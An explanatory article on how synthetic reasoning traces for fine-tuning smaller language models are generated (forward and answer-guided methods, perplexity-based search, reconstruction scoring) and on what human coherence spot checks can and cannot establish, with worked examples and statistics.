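# Synthetic reasoning traces for fine-tuning smaller models: how they are written, how they are checked, and what the checks miss

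## What a synthetic reasoning trace is and why one is written

A synthetic reasoning trace is step-by-step thinking that a language model writes so that developers can train another model on it. The trace sits between an instruction, such as a question or a request for a story, and the response to that instruction. Some early datasets relied on reasoning written by people. But *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that writing out reasoning by hand costs considerably more than labelling an answer. Much of the research has therefore gone into having models write it.

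A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text that comes before it. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples chosen for a purpose, such as making the model better at arithmetic or at following instructions. The smaller model being fine-tuned is the student. The strong model that writes the traces is the annotator model, which need not have written the responses. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, took some of their responses from stories on a public writing forum and from classic literature. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) wrote the thinking that might have led to those texts, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from the result.

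A training example consists of an instruction, a reasoning trace and a response. The instruction might be "Five packs of pens, some of 4 and some of 6, hold 24 pens in all. How many packs of 6 are there?" and the response "2 packs of 6". The trace goes between them. A common layout encloses the trace in a pair of "think" tags so that software can separate it from the response. *ThinkPatterns-21k* (Wen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout. The software developer Armin Ronacher remarks that the industry has made reasoning traces sound exotic when they "really are just text", which the model emits before its final answer.

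The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the training objective in one line. Write $x$ for the instruction, $c$ for the trace, $y$ for the response and $\theta$ for the student's parameters. Training then looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, c \oplus y)\big],$$

where $c \oplus y$ is the trace with the response attached to its end and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that grows as the student gives the correct next token a lower probability. The student has only $x$ to start from, and the penalty covers every token of the trace as well as every token of the response. In other words, the student learns to produce the thinking, and does not merely read it on the way to the answer. Some developers reverse the order and train on $y \oplus c$, the response first and an explanation after it. That makes for faster answers, but the student then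 no longer breaks a problem into parts before committing itself.

### Solving first, or explaining afterwards

Developers get traces in two ways. In forward generation, the strong model receives only the instruction and works through it, and the developers keep what it wrote. In answer-guided generation, the annotator model receives an existing response and writes thinking that leads to it.

In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) described an early form of the forward way called Fine-tune-CoT (CoT stands for chain of thought, another term for a trace). They gave their strong model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, a question followed by the words "Let's think step by step", collected its reasoning, and then prompted it for a final answer. They discarded any sample whose answer differed from the known one, and used the remaining questions,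 traces and answers to train students with between 0.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, the largest student scored 33% after fine-tuning on one trace per question. The same model scored 5% when it was only told to think step by step, and 15% after fine-tuning on answers without traces. Using 64 traces per question raised its score to 53%, compared with the strong model's 79%. The benefit depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fine-tuning on traces gave 57%, while fine-tuning on answers alone gave 76%.

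This procedure also uses the known answer, to decide which traces to keep. But the strong model had not seen that answer while writing, so it reached the right answer in the kept traces by using the question, what it already knew, or luck. Luck was not rare, as Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the strong model's correct completions on a set of questions about dates.

Answer-guided generation had appeared some months earlier, as a remedy for failed attempts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produce its own training data. The model attempted every question in a dataset, with a few worked examples in its prompt. The researchers kept the traces that ended in correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model for the next round. This loop stalls because the model never trains on the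 problems it cannot solve, which are the ones it most needs.

Their solution was to show the model the correct answer as a hint and ask again for a trace. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the prompt marked the right option as correct. If the new trace ended on that option, they added it to the training set without the hint, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". An ordinary attempt draws a trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, the traces the model tends to write given the question $x$, while a hinted attempt draws it from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where the model is also given the answer $y$. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the second distribution may be a better source of useful traces.

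Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop, and 72.5% with the loop and hints. These results do not isolate what the hints contributed, because hinted traces also added questions that would otherwise have been missing from the training data, about 8.5% of the total. Some of the gain may come from these harder questions rather than from the traces themselves. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but hinted traces covered just 0.5% of the questions, so this is weak evidence for or against hints. The hints had their clearest effect on adding long numbers. Without them, the model made little progress on sums of a given length until it could do the next shorter length, whereas with them it learned several lengths at once. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after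 a single round with hints.

Hints could also produce traces whose reasoning plainly didn't support the answer. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might be if he is drinking coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the dataset counts the train station as correct. A model that had seen hints during training wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and that therefore the answer is the train station. The hint had determined the answer regardless of the reasoning.

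### Why anyone works backward

*STaR* provided the answer only for questions that the model had failed. Later projects often show the annotator model a finished response for every example. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this practice "reverse chain-of-thought generation" in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. The motive they give is that expert-verified question-answer pairs are abundant, while the derivations that connect questions to answers are scarce. Most of the large collections of instructions and responses used to train chatbots also lack the reasoning in between. Writing that reasoning afterwards lets a developer reuse such a collection without changing the responses.

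The idea also applies to text other than questions and answers. For *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), researchers split web documents in two, with the second half serving as the answer. They gave both halves to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for the thoughts underlying the second half given the first, including the reasoning behind each claim and background knowledge the author had left out. They also told the model never to refer to the two halves by name.

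Open-ended tasks provide another reason. The filter in Fine-tune-CoT needs an answer key, and a short story has none. Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, needs a dependable signal of quality, and such a signal is hard to build for creative writing. Collecting forward traces from a stronger model is expensive, and they argue that it limits the student to that model's level. Starting from a well-liked story that a person has already written avoids both problems, because the story is known to be good and only the reasoning has to be supplied. Their training set combined about 20,000 traces worked out backward, for writing and other open-ended tasks, with forward traces from public datasets, mainly for mathematics, coding and science.

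Another reason to write synthetic traces is that developers usually cannot get forward traces from the leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer Claude models return an empty thinking field by default. Several of them may also refuse a request meant to draw the reasoning out in the response. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers pay for the raw reasoning tokens but see at most a summary. Google likewise offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. A summary makes a poor training trace because it condenses the steps that a student would need to practise. However, these models' responses are visible in full, so an annotator model can write thinking to fit them.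 The makers of some other models publish complete traces, which makes limited access a weaker reason for writing synthetic ones than it would be if every provider withheld them.

These reasons explain why there are so many answer-guided traces, but they leave open whether such a trace teaches what a forward trace would. Peng and colleagues, who also measure how much traces depend on the answer, are concerned that the annotator writes with the answer in view, while the student must later reason without it.

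### One problem, two traces

The pen problem is small enough to show what is at stake. A forward trace might run:

> Five packs of 4 would hold 20 pens. There are 24, so four are missing. Swapping a pack of 4 for a pack of 6 adds two pens. Two swaps add the missing four. So there are 2 packs of 6.

An annotator model that can see the response might write this instead:

> Try 2 packs of 6. They hold 12 pens, which leaves 12. Those fill 3 packs of 4, making 5 packs in all, as required. So there are 2 packs of 6.

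Both traces are coherent, in that their steps connect to one another, stay on the question and lead to the response. Both also have what this literature calls step validity, which means that each step, including the arithmetic, is true or follows from what precedes it.

The two traces differ in where the 2 comes from. With $s$ packs of 6, the number of pens is $6s + 4(5 - s) = 20 + 2s$, and the forward trace is this equation in words. It finds 2 by dividing the four missing pens by the two that each swap adds. The second trace starts with 2, and its remaining steps only check that number. The question specifies some packs of each size, so there could be 1, 2, 3 or 4 packs of 6, and that condition gives no reason to choose 2. If the total were 26 pens, the first method would give 3. The second, if it started with 2 again, would leave 14 pens, which packs of 4 cannot hold exactly, and it has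 no step for finding another number to try.

The opening line trains the student model to write "2" immediately after "Try", when it has only the question to work from. The student might learn to do this by working out the answer before it writes anything, in which case the written steps don't produce the answer. Or it might learn to open with a confident guess.

Trial and error is a legitimate method. A solver without the answer might begin with 1 pack of 6, find that the five packs hold only 22 pens, and move up to 2. The failed attempt would then explain why the solver tried 2, though a solver might also begin with 2 by luck. The annotator model could have given the argument about swaps even though it had seen the answer. "Answer-guided" describes how a trace was made. Answer-guided traces can vary in answer dependence, the extent to which their content relies on having seen the answer.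 In this trace, only the number 2 depends on the answer, and every statement after "Try 2" is true and in its proper place. But choosing 2 was the only step that required solving the problem, and the model took that number from the response.

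## How annotator models write thoughts for a given response

Both traces for the pen problem were coherent, and most instructions allow many more than two. Developers who show an annotator model the response can influence which trace it writes by using the prompt to describe the kind of thinking they want. They can also have the model write several candidates and keep the one that scores best on some measure.

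### Five kinds of thought for one response

Wen and colleagues used prompts alone to produce the traces in ThinkPatterns-21k. They randomly sampled 21,000 pairs from the English part of Infinity-Instruct, a public collection of instructions and responses, while balancing the types of task. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote five traces for each pair, about 105,000 in total. The instruction and response stayed the same across the five traces, so students trained on different kinds of trace differ only in the thinking they learned from and in random variation from training.

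Monologue traces are a stream of first-person thought. Decomposition traces follow a fixed series of headings, from scoping the problem to validating the solution. In self-ask traces, a mentor asks a learner open questions, and in self-debate traces, a "Proposition" and an "Opposition" argue about the solution. For self-critic traces, GPT-4o wrote a draft response and then commented on the draft's weaknesses. Average length varies little, from 1,218 tokens for decomposition to 1,487 for self-debate. Three people spot-checked a sample for coherence and relevance.

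All five prompts contain the question and the response, and call for thinking that reaches the response by "naturally steering toward the given answer". The self-critic prompt lists this steering, along with logical flaws and missing perspectives, among the points that the critical comments should cover. GPT-4o was thus supposed to criticize its draft only in ways that would bring it closer to the existing response.

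### Doubt on request

Besides a first-person voice, the monologue prompt requires initial confusion, moments of insight, self-correction and a suitable amount of hesitation. It also supplies phrases to use, such as "Ah! Now I understand..." and "No, no, it should be...". GPT-4o could see the response while it wrote these passages. They express doubt because the prompt required it, whether or not any step was uncertain.

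In one published monologue about the best safari destinations in Africa, a list of parks in Tanzania, Kenya, South Africa and Botswana is followed by "No, no, it should be... Namibia's Etosha National Park also deserves a spot". The phrase "No, no" introduces one more park here, although nothing was wrong with the earlier ones and all of them stay on the list. In a forward trace, a phrase like this often marks the point where one attempt failed and another replaced it.

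The same monologue includes five destinations, while the response lists ten, including gorilla parks in Uganda and Rwanda that are absent from the thinking. The self-critic trace for this question also doesn't match its response. Its comments recommend adding the best times to visit and a note on conservation, but the response contains neither. The response does add the two gorilla parks, which the comments don't mention. This example trains the student model to write a critique and then disregard it.

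A decomposition trace in the same dataset has the opposite fault. The question is what challenges the Bohemians faced as a minority, and the response has five headings: discrimination, political marginalisation, cultural suppression, religious intolerance and economic deprivation. The trace lists all five in the same order in its first step, before any analysis, which is the same fault as in "Try 2 packs of 6". The later steps elaborate on the list, and the last step includes the claim that historical examples and data help to ensure there are no gaps, although the trace cites neither.

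Other projects use similar prompts. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), which also trains models specifically to write traces, includes a prompt that asks for natural doubts, how each was resolved, and discarded alternatives. Commercial developers apparently make the same kind of request. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude, and reports that some of the prompts asked Claude to "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning behind a completed response". Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges in this campaign, but that total includes other work, such as grading answers against a rubric. It also says that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic competes with both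 companies, and its account doesn't describe how good the resulting traces were or what training on them achieved.

An annotator model can stage checking and exploration without knowing the answer. In *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2025) wanted GPT-4o to write long traces like those of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. They collected 1,000 outlines of o1's reasoning and showed GPT-4o the most relevant ones for each new question. GPT-4o then wrote its own outline and expanded it one step at a time. Without these examples, it didn't verify its reasoning or explore other solutions, and plain prompting rarely produced more than 1,000 tokens. The checking and exploring here too follow a borrowed pattern, but GPT-4o didn't have the reference answer while it wrote, so it could find a real mistake when it checked its work. Chae and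 colleagues used the answer only afterwards, to discard traces that had gone wrong, and kept 76%.

### What students gained from the five kinds

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on each kind of trace. They also trained another student of each size on the instructions and responses alone. They tested all the students on two benchmarks of general helpfulness. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions based on what real users ask, and Arena-Hard has 500 deliberately difficult ones. In both, a judge model compares the student's response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the student wins. The AlpacaEval scores below include a correction for length, since judge models tend to rate longer responses higher.

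| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | Arena-Hard, 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 11.5 | 20.8 | 29.5 | 40.8 | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Monologue | 24.7 | 25.3 | 44.7 | 47.9 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Decomposition | 18.7 | 32.3 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Self-ask | 21.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 47.0 | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
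| Self-debate | 22.0 | 34.6 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Self-critic | 21.9 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

On Arena-Hard, 6 of the 20 students trained with traces score below the student of the same size trained without them. This contradicts Wen and colleagues' claim that all the thinking patterns bring substantial improvements across model sizes. The 7B model scores 44.3 without traces and 31.2 with monologue traces, and the 32B model scores 68.0 without traces and 50.8 with decomposition traces. With 500 queries, the choice of queries alone could shift a score by roughly 4 points in either direction. The smallest declines may therefore be noise, but these two are far too large to be. Self-ask is the only kind that never falls below the baseline, and at 32B on Arena-Hard it is ahead by 0.1 points.

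The abstract is worded more cautiously. It says that smaller models benefit from "most" structured patterns and that decomposition does harm at 32B. It also describes monologue as broadly effective, which fits every size except 7B.

Results are much better on AlpacaEval 2, where 19 of the 20 students score above their baselines. Self-critic traces raise the 7B model's score from 20.8 to 36.4 on AlpacaEval 2 but lower it from 44.3 to 39.2 on Arena-Hard, so testing on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have made these traces look like a clear success.

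Wen and colleagues suggest that a rigid structure holds larger models back. They illustrate this with sample outputs from the 14B model, but that model did better with decomposition than with no trace. Rigidity also doesn't explain why the monologue, the least structured format, harmed the 7B model so much.

The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that answer-guided traces often help a student compared with no traces, and sometimes hurt it badly. It included no students trained on forward traces for the same instructions, so it can't show how much worse the students did because the annotator had seen the response. A clean comparison would be hard to make because a forward trace usually ends in its own response, so the responses would differ as well as the thinking.

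### Searching for a trace that predicts the response

Reverse-engineered reasoning (REER), a method from Wang and colleagues, treats the trace an annotator writes from a single prompt as a draft and searches for a better one. Because a story has no answer key, they score each trace by how well a language model predicts the existing response when given that trace.

The measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprised a model is by a text. For an instruction $x$, a trace $c$ and a response $y$ made up of $T$ tokens, it is

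$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, c) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response after reading the instruction, the trace and the response so far. A lower value means a better prediction. REER looks for

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, c),$$

the trace that makes the known response least surprising. Nobody can try every possible trace, so the search improves one draft piece by piece:

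1. The annotator model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads the instruction and the response and drafts a complete trace, which the procedure divides into segments.
2. For one segment at a time, the model writes several more detailed versions. It again sees the response, together with the segments it has already revised and those still to come.
3. The procedure puts each version into the trace in turn and computes the perplexity of the response. The original segment competes as well, and the version with the lowest perplexity stays.
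4. The search ends when the perplexity reaches a target or after a set number of rounds.

Since the original segment is always a candidate, the selection rule guarantees that perplexity can't rise from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues present the drop in perplexity across their dataset as confirmation that the synthesis works, but a separate test is needed to show whether the resulting traces are better for a student.

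An invented example shows which traces score best. Suppose the response is "The hero hands the crown back and walks home alone", and each of its ten words is one token. The draft trace contains only the thought that the story needs an ending, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is then $(0.1^{10})^{-1/10} = 10$, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words at every step. A second version adds the thought that the hero never wanted the throne and ought to give it up. If this raises each probability to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2. A third version quotes the response. Because the words are already in the trace, the model might give each of them a probability of 0.95, for a perplexity of $1/0.95$, or about 1.05.

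The search would keep the version that quotes. Partial copying also lowers perplexity. If a trace quoted five of the ten words and the other five stayed at a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be about 3.2, slightly better than the 3.3 from a plan that tripled the probability of every word to 0.3. A low score means that the response is easy to predict from the trace, which can result from either a good reason or a leaked answer. Other researchers therefore treat a highly predictable answer as a warning sign.

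REER relies on the wording of its prompts to prevent copying. The first prompt has the annotator declare, "I PROMISE I will NOT copy the solution". It also bans the past tense, so that the trace reads as a plan for something not yet written. Peng and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling a model not to include any information from its solution in the explanation that followed.

Other parts of REER's prompts have the opposite effect. The first prompt tells the annotator to write thinking that corresponds precisely to the finished text and, for longer tasks, to include an outline or draft at the end of the trace. The revision prompt tells the annotator to compare a segment with the target text and look for ways to align them more closely. If the segment belongs to the draft, the new version should contain specific content and be "neither too vague nor a direct copy". The annotator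 has to judge when specific content becomes a direct copy, and the score favours the candidates that come closest to copying or do copy.

Two filters then remove faulty traces. The first discards a trace if phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" occur in its final tenth, because a student trained on it might never finish thinking. The second discards traces that keep repeating the same short runs of words. Wang and colleagues introduced both after seeing repetitive, degenerate thinking during fine-tuning. Neither filter compares the trace with the response, so a trace that quoted the response's ending once would pass if it had no such phrases in its final tenth.

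Leakage is harder to define in open-ended writing than in the pen problem. Writers do make drafts, so it is sensible for a student model to learn to draft before it writes. The problem is a draft whose content comes from the given response instead of from earlier reasoning in the trace. A trace that states the ending with nothing leading up to it has the same flaw as "Try 2 packs of 6".

### What the search contributed

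The student trained on these traces, DeepWriter-8B, did well for its size. It scored 91.3 on LongBench-Write, which tests very long texts, against 83.1 for GPT-4o. It came close to GPT-4o on HelloBench, which uses requests from real users, but trailed it in all six areas of WritingBench, which covers professional and creative writing. Judge models gave all these scores. Wang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. In the table, the WritingBench average is the mean of its six areas, and the HelloBench column covers free-form text such as story continuations.

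| Training data | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, free-form text | WritingBench average | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| First drafts, no search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| No reflection phrases | 87.0 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 62.0 |
| None of the backward-written data | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 | 57.7 |

The search made a difference on every measure. On LongBench-Write, the student trained on unrefined first drafts was barely better than one trained without any of the backward-written examples. But the search also makes traces longer and more detailed, and the comparison with first drafts doesn't separate that effect from the effect of choosing by perplexity. A comparison with random picks from the same rewrites would have separated the two.

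The drop in the last row is the largest, but it is harder to interpret because removing those examples took away the stories and essays along with the thinking. The student was then trained only on mathematics, coding and science. The experiments don't include a student trained on the same stories and essays without traces, which would show what the thinking itself added.

For the third row, Wang and colleagues removed the requests for phrases like "Hmm, maybe" and "Wait, that's a bit..." from the prompts. Most scores fell a little, but the literature and arts score fell by 8.5 points. Students trained with the phrases wrote "let me think", "maybe" and "wait" fairly often in their own thinking, while those trained without them relied on a few formulas such as "first" and "next". So expressions of doubt can be useful to a student even when the annotator was prompted to write them. This may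 be because "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward" makes a second idea likely to follow, whether or not the first had failed. The evidence comes from writing tasks, where a second idea is often welcome, so it may not apply to problems with one right answer.

*OPERA* (2026), a later method for open-ended tasks, also selects by perplexity but applies it to the thinking. At each point of reflection, a model writes several possible next steps and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. It writes the response only after the trace is complete, so the score can't reward steps for copying the response. The score favours predictable steps. The paper equates this predictability with logical consistency, but a familiar mistake is also easy to predict.

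### Reconstructing what a person did

Perplexity depends on the exact words of the response. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test of whether a model can work out from the trace the gist of what someone did. The aim is to imitate particular people, so the "response" is something a real person said or wrote, and the trace is a guess at what that person was thinking.

Zhu and colleagues use "reasoning" for the process that actually led to an action and "rationalisation" for an explanation written with the action already known. Many rationalisations can fit a single action. In their example, someone orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but thirst would point more naturally to water, whereas "I like orange juice" explains the choice.

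In one method, an annotator model sees the person's action and writes four candidate traces for it. A second model call gets the situation and one candidate, but not the action, and predicts what the person did. A judge model compares each prediction with the real action for style, intent and values, and the method keeps the trace that led to the closest match. For example, if the person didn't drink water, "I was feeling thirsty" would be rejected if it led to a prediction of water and another trace led to a closer match.

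The data came from eight people: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. Zhu and colleagues put the selected traces in a prompt beside examples of the person's past behaviour and asked a model what the person would say next, rather than fine-tuning a student on the traces. Excluding ties, a judge preferred these predictions to ones based on a single unselected trace in 54.7% of comparisons using Qwen3-8B and 53.5% using GPT-5-mini.

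These gains over an even split are small, and in the main test the same judge selected the traces and scored the outcome. A judge from a different family gave 52.1% (confidence interval 50.4% to 53.9%) instead of 54.7%. Two human raters gave 60.7%, but they read only 100 pairs. The researchers also trained the annotator using the reconstruction score as a reward. This gave their best result, 70.0%, for a 4-billion-parameter annotator on the prime ministers, but an 8-billion-parameter annotator trained the same way scored exactly 50%.

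A trace can score well on reconstruction, as on perplexity, by simply stating the action. "I'll have an orange juice" would allow a perfect reconstruction and explain nothing. The prompt therefore forbids the annotator to quote or allude to the action, and the trained version adds a penalty when the trace repeats the action word for word or paraphrases it closely. The annotator may have learned even the preferred explanation, "I like orange juice", only from the order. That is acceptable for predicting the same person's next order, since a preference is likely to persist, but it would be less useful to a student model that had to choose a drink for a stranger. Zhu and colleagues caution that a successful reconstruction does not establish that a trace recovered the person's true reasoning.

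### Thoughts inside ordinary text

Annotators can also add thoughts to text that contains no instruction. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* did this for web documents cut in two. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) places thoughts at many points within a passage. Its annotator, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reads a chunk of pretraining text, the general text from which a model first learns language, and chooses where a thought would help and what it should contain. It leaves the original words unchanged. The annotator sees the whole chunk, so each thought can draw on the text that follows it.

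A student model then trains on the mixture of text and answer-guided thoughts. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it has to write its own thought and continue the passage without seeing the rest. A judge model rewards it if the continuation matches the original well enough.

The results depended on the student model. Llama-3-8B, which had little ability on the five reasoning benchmarks, averaged 10.0% after further training on plain text and 22.2% after the same amount of training on text with thoughts. Adding the reinforcement learning raised the average to 33.9%. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that a much larger annotator put into the thoughts.

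Qwen3-8B started as a much stronger model, and training on the annotator's inserted thoughts made it worse. Its score on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 90.7% to 63.9%, compared with 82.2% after training on plain text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised writing its own thoughts, then raised the score to 89.1%.

*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) extends the idea to software. It starts from a finished code repository and reconstructs a process that could have produced it, including the overall plan, the order in which a developer worked on the files, and the tool use.

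### Rewarding the response alone

In an older approach, the model being trained writes its own thoughts instead of learning from supplied ones. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two universities, describes a version called Thought Preference Optimization. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write down its thoughts and then respond, and collected eight attempts at each instruction. A judge model evaluated only the responses, without access to the thoughts. The researchers then paired the best attempt with the worst, thoughts included, trained the model to prefer the better one, and repeated the process for up to four rounds.

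Because the judge never reads the thoughts, staged hesitation is rewarded only if it improves the response. The model also has no finished response to work toward. The most successful version asked for a draft and an evaluation of it, much like a self-critic trace in ThinkPatterns-21k, but the model wrote its final response after the evaluation and could act on it.

At first, asking the model for thoughts lowered its AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 17.3. After one round of training, the thinking model still scored lower than a version trained in the same way to respond directly, but it moved ahead in the second round. The best AlpacaEval scores were 52.5 with thoughts and 48.4 without, and the best Arena-Hard scores were 37.3 and 33.0.

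The thoughts in this experiment only had to help the model that wrote them. Zhu and colleagues found that such thoughts may be of little use to other models. As a comparison for their own method, they trained a model to write both the thinking and the action, and rewarded only the action. They then gave its thinking to an untrained model as worked examples. The untrained model's outputs won 38.4% of comparisons against outputs based on ordinary answer-guided traces.

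## What a spot check for coherence can establish

Perplexity and reconstruction can both score a trace without anyone reading it. For ThinkPatterns-21k, Wen and colleagues used human readers to check for coherence, meaning that the steps connect, stay on the question and lead to the response. Readers can often judge this from the text alone, without solving the problem themselves.

It is easy to confuse coherence with other qualities. To judge step validity, a reader may have to work out whether each step is right. The response can be true whatever the steps are like. Persuasiveness is the effect a trace has on its reader, and a confident tone can produce that effect with no argument behind it. The pen problem from earlier (five packs of 4 or 6 pens, 24 pens in all, and the response "2 packs of 6") can show how these qualities come apart. This trace is coherent but contains a false step:

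> Packs of 6 alone would need 24 ÷ 6 = 4 packs. But the packs come in two sizes, so half of them must be packs of 4. Half of 4 is 2. So there are 2 packs of 6.

Each sentence takes up the one before, and the response is correct. But nothing in the question makes the two sizes equally common, and the fifth pack has disappeared. The next trace has the opposite problem, as every statement in it is true but the order is wrong:

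> Two swaps add the missing four pens. So there are 2 packs of 6. Swapping a pack of 4 for a pack of 6 adds two pens. There are 24 pens. Five packs of 4 would hold 20.

Someone checking the statements one at a time would pass this trace. Someone reading for coherence would stop at "the missing four pens", since nothing has yet explained why any are missing. A third trace is persuasive but has no content:

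> This is a classic mixed-pack problem, and it is easy to slip up, so let me take care. Setting up the totals and solving in the usual way gives 2. Checking this against the question confirms it. So there are 2 packs of 6.

It mentions a calculation and a check but includes neither. A hurried reader might well call it coherent.

### The check on ThinkPatterns-21k

Wen and colleagues had three annotators spot-check a sample of the traces for logical coherence and relevance to the original instruction. They describe the check in three sentences and claim only that it helped to ensure "the basic quality" of the approach.

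The paper doesn't report how many traces the annotators read, how those traces were chosen, or whether more than one person read each trace. It also doesn't say how often the annotators agreed, how many traces they rejected, or whether a rejection led to a deleted trace, a new prompt or nothing. The check isn't mentioned again in the discussion of the experiments and limitations. The appendix includes the prompts for GPT-4o but no instructions for the annotators.

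The second criterion was relevance to the instruction, not agreement with the response. The self-ask dialogue about safari destinations, for example, discusses the Serengeti, the Maasai Mara and Kruger National Park, then the effects of tourism and how to choose a trip. It is orderly and stays on the subject, so it could pass both criteria even though it does nothing to explain seven of the ten destinations in the response.

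### What a clean sample would show

Suppose the annotators had read 100 traces, drawn at random from all 105,000, and found no flaws. Some flawed traces could still remain, because a random sample can miss them. If a share $p$ of all traces is flawed and readers notice a fraction $s$ of the flaws they meet, the chance that $n$ traces all pass is $(1 - sp)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

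$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}.$$

With $n = 100$ and perfect readers ($s = 1$), the bound is 2.95%, or about 3,100 traces. If the readers catch only 60% of flaws, it rises to 4.9%, or about 5,200 traces. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes, again assuming the readers found no flaws.

| Traces read | Readers catch every flaw | Readers catch 60% | Readers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
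| 20 | 13.9% | 23.2% | no bound |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 29.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Reading more traces can make up for careless readers, but not for readers who never notice a certain kind of flaw. If $s$ is zero for that flaw, every trace in the dataset could have it and the readers would still report none. The bound therefore applies only to flaws that the readers were looking for and able to see. It also requires a random sample, so it would not hold for the first hundred traces in a file or the hundred shortest.

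Each of the five kinds of thought in ThinkPatterns-21k needs its own sample. Each kind came from a different prompt, so one prompt can fail while the others work, and each student trained on only one kind. A sample of 100 spread evenly over the dataset has 20 traces of each kind. If all 20 are sound, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate for that kind is 13.9%, or about 2,900 of its 21,000 traces. If a tenth of the decomposition traces were flawed and all the others were sound, this mixed sample would miss the problem 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. A sample of 100 decomposition traces would miss it about three times in 100,000.

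Five samples of 100 would total about 680,000 tokens, or roughly half a million words, at the average lengths Wen and colleagues report. One person reading at an ordinary pace would need more than 30 hours to read them, before checking anything.

### When two readers agree

A second reader helps to show whether "coherent" means the same thing to different people. Simple agreement can mislead here, because two readers who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

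$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each reader handed out the same number of passes and fails at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Take two readers who have each judged the same 100 traces:

| | Second reader passes | Second reader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reader passes | 90 | 4 |
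| First reader fails | 4 | 2 |

The two readers agree on 92 of the 100 traces, so $p_o = 0.92$. Each passed 94 traces, so chance alone would give $p_e = 0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$. Kappa is then $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887)$, or about 0.29. Raw agreement is high mainly because both readers passed the same 90 traces. Of the ten traces that at least one reader rejected, both rejected only two. Kappa tends to be low when failures are rare, so the full table of the readers' verdicts is more informative than either figure.

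*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge model-written solutions to hard physics questions. In a pilot, six annotators independently scored 18 traces on several scales, including coherence. The most common coherence score accounted for 92.2% of 103 judgements. The researchers concluded that the coherence score "carried almost no information" and dropped it from the main study.

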